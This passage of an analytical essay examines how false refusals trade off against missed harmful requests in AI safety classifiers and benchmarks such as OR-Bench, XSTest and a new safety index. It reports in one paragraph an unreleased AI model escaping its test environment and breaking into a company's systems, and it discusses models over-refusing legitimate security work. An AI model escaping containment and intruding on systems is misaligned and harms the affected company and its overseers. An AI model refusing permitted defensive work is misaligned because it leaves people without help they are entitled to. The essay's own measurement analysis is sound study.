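The number of false refusals counted depends on the definition. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. If Fable 5 blocks such a tester, Anthropic counts the block as intended, but the tester would call it a false refusal. Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which may not be clear from the request. But Anthropic does count blocks on debugging as errors, and a better classifier could remove many of them.

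### An 85% fall in biology fallbacks

On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in the other direction. In the company's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help far more often with questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still handed over requests that Anthropic considered dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecule design, but they now went to the newer Opus 5.

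Anthropic said it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that a malicious expert could disguise weapons work as ordinary research. Vaccine makers, for instance, sometimes have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Anthropic knew that blocking so much would frustrate legitimate users, but considered misuse potentially catastrophic.

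For the update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Its diagram shows the boundary moving to allow more requests, and the company says the classifier also became better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones. The definition, the threshold and the curve therefore all apparently changed.

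An 85% fall in fallbacks is a joint gain only if misses also fell, and a clear improvement in judgement only if misses did not rise much. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate. To see why the miss rate matters, suppose, as an invented example, that the launch filter had a d' of 3 and blocked 90% of harmless biology requests, and the new one blocks 13.5%, which is 85% fewer.

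| Filter | d' | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 3 | 90% | 0.001% |
| Same classifier, looser threshold | 3 | 13.5% | 2.9% |
| Better classifier, looser threshold | 4 | 13.5% | 0.19% |
| Much better classifier, misses unchanged | 5.4 | 13.5% | 0.001% |

The last three filters would all produce the reported fall in fallbacks. In the third row, the classifier has improved considerably but still misses about 200 times as many harmful requests as at launch. Whether that increase is acceptable in exchange for helping so many more people depends on how harmful the missed requests are.

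These figures depend heavily on the assumed bell curves, and the real increase in misses may have been tiny. If the harmful requests all score far above the boundary, Anthropic could move the boundary a long way through the safety margin without missing more of them. The launch filter also resembled a detector for the whole subject of biology, so replacing it with one that detects dangerous biology could easily have improved the trade-off curve. Still, the refusal rate of a filter that blocks almost everything is very little evidence of how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

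### When a false refusal helps an attacker

In security work, a false refusal can reduce safety as well as helpfulness, though most discussions of the trade-off treat it only as a loss of helpfulness. Bianco (2026) makes this argument in *The safety penalty*, written for Talos, Cisco's security research group. When a model refuses to help analyse malware during an attack, defenders have to do the work by hand while the attacker continues.

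Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model with fewer restrictions, but this delayed its response. The case shows that this kind of error can occur while a company is responding to an attack, but it is a single incident, and Bianco gives no refusal rates. Bianco also doesn't name the model that refused, so the case isn't evidence about Fable 5 in particular.

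A developer who averages over all users can easily underestimate the harm from false refusals. Suppose that one false refusal in 100 delays someone who is responding to an attack, and that this is 50 times as bad as an ordinary false refusal. The average false refusal is then about 1.5 times as bad as an ordinary one, so the best threshold is looser than it would be if all false refusals were ordinary. But loosening the threshold for everyone would be a crude remedy, since it would mostly affect the other 99 cases.

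Bianco also argues that attackers don't face this penalty, because they can use unrestricted models. To the extent that he is right, blocking them on Fable 5 prevents less harm. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since it considers it low-risk to find flaws that other tools can already find. They disagree about harder tasks. Bianco believes that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while Anthropic is trying to withhold a level of skill in finding and exploiting flaws that it says other widely available models lack. They could therefore disagree about the right threshold even if they agreed on how often the filter makes each kind of error.

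They do agree about some of the errors. Anthropic's July list counts incident response and malware analysis as benign, so Anthropic would also consider it a mistake to block that work. Its filters seem to have remained less precise in this area than in others. The help page tells users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity, and says that, as of September 2026, false positives were lowest for the filters on biology, copying and AI development. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that these three filters block before any answer appears, so some legitimate users pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

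Later versions kept the filters. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, reported that Fable 5.1 arrived in early September with new security and privacy safeguards. When Fable 5.2 followed in November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said it still had strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded. This could reduce false refusals for defenders without loosening the filter for everyone. But a security team that hasn't applied before an attack begins will still be subject to the general filter.

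## How the choice of requests and scores shapes the measured trade-off

Anthropic and a penetration tester would count Fable 5's false refusals differently, because they disagree about which requests the model should answer. Anyone who builds a benchmark makes similar decisions when choosing the requests, labeling them as harmful or harmless, and deciding how to score the replies. These choices can make the same models appear to face a steep trade-off or almost none.

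### A correlation of 0.89, and one near zero

The best-known evidence for a steep trade-off comes from OR-Bench. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families and found that models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They concluded that most models simply traded over-refusal for safety. The final version of the paper appeared in 2025, but the models date from 2023 and 2024.

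A few models already broke the pattern of safer models refusing more harmless prompts. GPT-4 Turbo refused 12.7% of the harmless prompts, the same as the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but was much safer. Other new versions followed the pattern. Llama 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama 2 but answered more toxic ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro was safer than Gemini 1.0 Pro but refused 88% of the harmless prompts, up from 9.7%.

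These refusal rates come from OR-Bench's hard subset, which contains prompts that at least three large models had refused. Choosing prompts this way inflates the rates. Claude 2.1, for example, refused 99.8% of the hard subset but 73% of the full set. The selection also disadvantages the models whose refusals were used to choose the prompts, so it may account for some of the improvement in later models.

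Including more borderline harmless requests in a test also makes false refusals rise more when a model becomes more cautious. Suppose that a model's scores average 3 for harmful requests, 0 for ordinary harmless requests and 2 for borderline harmless ones, with a spread of 1 in each group. Lowering the cut-off for refusal from 2 to 1.5 reduces misses from 15.9% to 6.7%. On a test with ordinary requests, false refusals rise from 2.3% to 6.7%. On a test with borderline requests, they rise from 50% to 69%, an increase more than four times as large in percentage points.

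In May 2026, Hasan and Biswas published a larger audit, which found almost no correlation (−0.03) between false refusals and unsafe answers. If the models had differed mainly in how readily they refused, the correlation would have been strongly negative. The audit used over seven million replies from their 21 open models. Besides OR-Bench and XSTest, it included prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups that includes subtle hate speech, and BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia.

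Much of this result comes from one unusual model, Airavata, which had by far the most false refusals on OR-Bench and also gave many unsafe answers. Without it, the correlation calculated from the OR-Bench results is about −0.38. A rank correlation, which gives less influence to extreme values, is about −0.3 even with Airavata included. The audit therefore shows some sign of a trade-off, though a much weaker one than Cui and colleagues found.

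The two studies also measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of toxic prompts, while Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A model that corrects the premise of a toxic prompt instead of refusing does badly on the first measure but well on the second.

Newer models did not consistently break the pattern in the audit. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, unsafe answers on OR-Bench fell from 4.3% in version 1.5 to 0.16% in version 2.5. False refusals rose from 0.85% in version 1.5 to 2.9% in version 2, then fell to 0.80% in version 2.5. But DeepSeek's R1 models, among the newest in the audit, gave unsafe answers to 16% and 30% of toxic prompts. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, false refusals fell from 10.4% to 3.7%, while unsafe answers rose from none to about three in 650 prompts, a difference that could be chance. The audit included no proprietary models, so we can't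 tell from it whether the leading systems of 2026 break the pattern.

The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and Teuken, a European model, refused 4.6%. On XSTest, the reported rates were 1.6% for Airavata and 11.1% for Teuken. (All the XSTest rates are whole multiples of 1/450, so they are probably shares of all 450 questions, not of the 250 safe ones. Correcting this would raise both rates but leave the order unchanged.)

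### What a correlation across models measures

A correlation across models depends on how much they differ in judgement and how much they differ in threshold. The earlier formulas for d' and c can be rearranged to give

z(H) = −c + d'/2 and z(FA) = −c − d'/2.

A higher c lowers both correct and false refusals, while a higher d' raises correct refusals and lowers false ones. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of c across the models, and σ_d that of d'. If c and d' vary independently, the correlation between z(H) and z(FA) is

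(σ_c² − σ_d²/4) / (σ_c² + σ_d²/4).

The correlation is 1 if all the models have the same d', −1 if they all have the same c, and 0 if d' varies twice as much as c. A correlation of 0.89 would mean that c varied about twice as much as d' among the models that Cui and colleagues tested.

The correlation describes a particular group of models. It would fall if some developers improved their models' judgement and others didn't, although every model would still have a trade-off curve. A correlation near zero therefore wouldn't show that models can become more cautious without becoming less helpful. Nor does a correlation of 0.89 show that safer models have to be less helpful.

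Models seem to differ a lot in how readily they refuse. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They used a statistical method that infers a few underlying traits from performance on individual questions. Three traits explained most of the variation between models, and one of them was how strictly a model refuses.

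To measure how much caution reduces helpfulness, researchers have to change the refusal threshold within one model. Cui and colleagues did something close to this by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo a system prompt that told it to be helpful and safe. Its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. Its d' was about 1.4 before and after, so the prompt moved the threshold without improving the model's ability to tell toxic prompts from harmless ones.

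### An index of harms that almost everyone condemns

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026). The index combines four public tests, including a version of OR-Bench, with the company's own test of whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones about the same type of harm.

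The index deliberately covers only harms that are nearly universally condemned and have no legitimate use, in areas such as child safety, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, as well as data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis presents this as a starting point and plans to add more nuanced harms later.

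This is a sensible way to compare models on harms nobody wants them to assist with, but it tends to make the trade-off look small because it leaves out many of the requests that cause it. If a request has no legitimate use, no shopkeeper sends the same words as the thief. The table shows the effect for an invented model with a d' of 5 on clear-cut requests and 1.5 on dual-use ones. Moving c from 0 to −0.5 makes the model stricter.

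| Requests | Threshold (c) | False refusals | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Clear-cut | −0.5 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Dual-use | 0 | 23% | 23% |
| Dual-use | −0.5 | 40% | 11% |

The choice of threshold changes the two error rates by 12 and 17 percentage points on the dual-use requests, but by less than two points each on the clear-cut requests. A reader who saw only the clear-cut results could easily conclude that the choice hardly matters.

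The index also compares whole systems, not just models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open models without safety classifiers. This reflects what a malicious user could do with each, but a proprietary model may score higher than an open one because of the classifiers in its developer's service.

### The weight in a combined score

The index combines the two rates in a weighted average that counts refusals of harmful requests more heavily. Artificial Analysis says it does this because the harms are serious. Any combined score needs a weight, and the choice of weight can determine which model ranks first.

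Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 98%.

| Weight on refusals, compared with answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 89.5 | 94.0 |
| 2 to 1 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| 3 to 1 | 94.25 | 92.0 |

B scores higher with equal weights, but A scores higher with weights of 3 to 1. The two models distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well (d' is 3.2 for A and 3.3 for B), but their thresholds are very different (c is −0.7 for A and 0.4 for B). The weights therefore mostly determine which threshold gets the higher score.

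The weights also imply a view of how bad each error is. With weights of 3 to 1, a one-point rise in the miss rate counts as much as a three-point rise in the false refusal rate. If 1% of real requests are harmful, there are 99 harmless requests for each harmful one, so these weights treat one miss as 3 × 99 = 297 times as bad as one false refusal. Even equal weights are not neutral, because they treat a miss as 99 times as bad.

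A developer who wants a high score will adjust the model to suit the weights. With a d' of 3 and equal weights, the best threshold gives 6.7% of each error. If misses count three times as much as false refusals, the best threshold gives 12.8% false refusals and 3.1% misses. The developer can therefore raise the score by nearly doubling the model's false refusals, without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

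### Disputed labels

Some requests have no obviously correct label. OR-Bench counts requests for help with legal, authorised access to restricted data as harmless, but the model can't check the authorisation, and someone without it could word a request the same way.

Three language models labelled OR-Bench's prompts as safe or harmful. Judged against expert labels, they passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe and rejected 4% of safe ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before this check, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts.

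Selecting hard prompts could concentrate these labelling mistakes, since models presumably refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. If a mislabelled prompt were ten times as likely as a correctly labelled one to enter the hard subset, about 15% of that subset would actually be harmful. A model that refused every harmful prompt and no harmless ones would then be scored as having a false refusal rate of about 15%, and these errors in the test could be mistaken for a limit of the model.

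The labels also depend on how strict the labellers are. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a labeller but left it out because they found it too conservative. When tested, it refused 91% of the hard subset. With stricter labellers, some of these refusals would have counted as correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three labellers, yet it refused 88% of the same prompts when asked to answer them. The other two labellers may have outvoted it on many of these prompts, or it may have been more lenient when labelling prompts than when answering them.

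Even when the labels are correct, an average can hide differences in how a model treats groups of people, such as being too strict about one group and too lenient about another. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Hasan and Biswas give the example of a similar model, Llama 3 8B, refusing to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish. Also on ToxiGen, Airavata gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of toxic prompts overall but 9% of those about mental disability.

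### Partial answers in a yes-or-no score

Many replies are neither refusals nor full answers, but most scores count them as one or the other. Cui and colleagues themselves call refusal "a false binary". Röttger and colleagues originally graded replies to XSTest on a scale with several levels, while a Stanford collection of results for 81 models records each reply only as correct or incorrect.

The same model can get very different results depending on the test and the scoring. Hasan and Biswas found that Qwen2.5-72B made no errors of either kind on XSTest. In their study of 13 models, Gupta and Tanwisuth measured a d' of 2.35 for the same model, which corresponds to an error rate of about 12% for each kind at a balanced threshold. The tests differed, since Gupta and Tanwisuth also used HarmBench and added system prompts. The scoring differed too, because they counted safe advice and clarifying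 questions about harmful requests as misses, and Hasan and Biswas did not.

Even with an agreed set of categories, judges can disagree about partial answers. Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every reply. The false refusal rates they measured across models and tests had a correlation of 0.99, but the rates of unsafe answers had a correlation of only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge found unsafe answers to 0.11% of toxic prompts and the other to 1.12%. The judges disagreed mainly about replies that combined a warning with some help. A study that used a different judge for each of two models could therefore find a large joint gain that didn't exist.

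A human check didn't settle which judge was right. One of the researchers reviewed 50 replies on which the judges had supposedly disagreed, and agreed with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. The two figures can't both be correct if the judges disagreed on all 50.

### When the test runs out of room

A test can also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between good models. The Stanford collection marks XSTest as saturated. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed WildGuardTest, which measures how well models detect harmful content and refusals, from another of its indexes for the same reason.

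Small tests reach this limit sooner. Gupta and Tanwisuth had only 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests that all 13 models received. They kept d' finite by using the formulas

H = (correct refusals + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1)

FA = (false refusals + 0.5) / (harmless requests + 1).

A model that makes no errors in one run through these requests gets an H of 8.5/9 = 0.944 and an FA of 0.5/21 = 0.024. Its d' is then 1.59 + 1.98, or about 3.6, which is the highest d' any model can get in one run. With all 850 requests that the open models received, the maximum is about 6.0.

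Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.08 because the models answered each request under several system prompts, and pooling these replies raises the maximum. But repeating the same eight requests doesn't show how a model would handle other harmful requests. If a model missed none of eight randomly chosen requests, its true miss rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. With 600 requests, that upper limit would be 0.5%.

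A saturated test, on which models already make no errors, can mislead people on both sides of the debate. Some may conclude that the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness has disappeared. Others, seeing no further joint gains in later models, may think progress has reached a limit. A harder test could show that both conclusions are wrong.

### A test that could separate the two readings

A better test would give an older and a newer system the same requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that their estimates of d' changed when they used a different subset, so figures from separate tests are hard to compare. Most of the requests should be private so that developers can't train on them. Artificial Analysis now uses private data for 45% of the index that dropped WildGuardTest, up from 25%, partly to guard against such gaming. Testers should also avoid selecting requests because one of the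 two systems refused them.

They would then measure each system at several thresholds. For a safety filter, they could move the cut-off directly. For a model without an adjustable threshold, they could send each request 20 times and use the share of refusals as a rough score. They would compare how many harmful requests each system missed at the same false refusal rates, such as 1% and 5%. If the newer system missed fewer at every rate, its curve would have improved over that range.

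Graders would score each partial answer on how much of a legitimate user's need it met and, separately, on how much it would help a malicious user. At least two graders should score each answer without knowing which system wrote it. The testers could then check whether the result changed when they counted partial answers more or less strictly.

The error bars on the results would need to reflect more than the number of requests. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the choice of prompts, mistakes by the evaluating model and variation in replies to the same prompt as sources of substantial uncertainty. If each system gets a separate sample, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misses from 3% to 2% requires about 3,800 harmful requests per system. Giving both systems the same requests would probably reduce that number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about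 ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score on several benchmarks. That could greatly reduce the testing needed to compare how strict models are, but ten questions can't reveal a miss that happens once in a thousand requests.

Testers need to report results for dual-use requests separately, because a large improvement on clear-cut requests could otherwise hide a lack of progress on dual-use ones. Some of the dual-use requests should have identical wording but come from people with different purposes. Testers would run these first with the text alone and then with relevant information, such as a verified job or the earlier conversation. Graders would count what each group of users received, because a single label for each text wouldn't account for their different purposes.

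If crude methods caused most of the tension, newer systems should keep reducing misses on dual-use requests at the same false refusal rate, without extra information about the user. They might do this by writing better partial answers, which would show up in the graded scores. If missing information is the main limit, progress on dual-use requests should slow while progress on clear-cut ones continues. Progress on dual-use requests should then resume when testers add information about the user. Testing several generations of models would make it easier to distinguish such a limit from a single disappointing version.

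The testers could also show the measured curves to several developers and ask each to choose a threshold. The developers would probably choose different values of c, as they do now. But if the strictest and most lenient choices led to nearly the same number of false refusals and misses in real traffic, those differences would affect few people, and the remaining trade-off would have little practical importance even though the curve still sloped.
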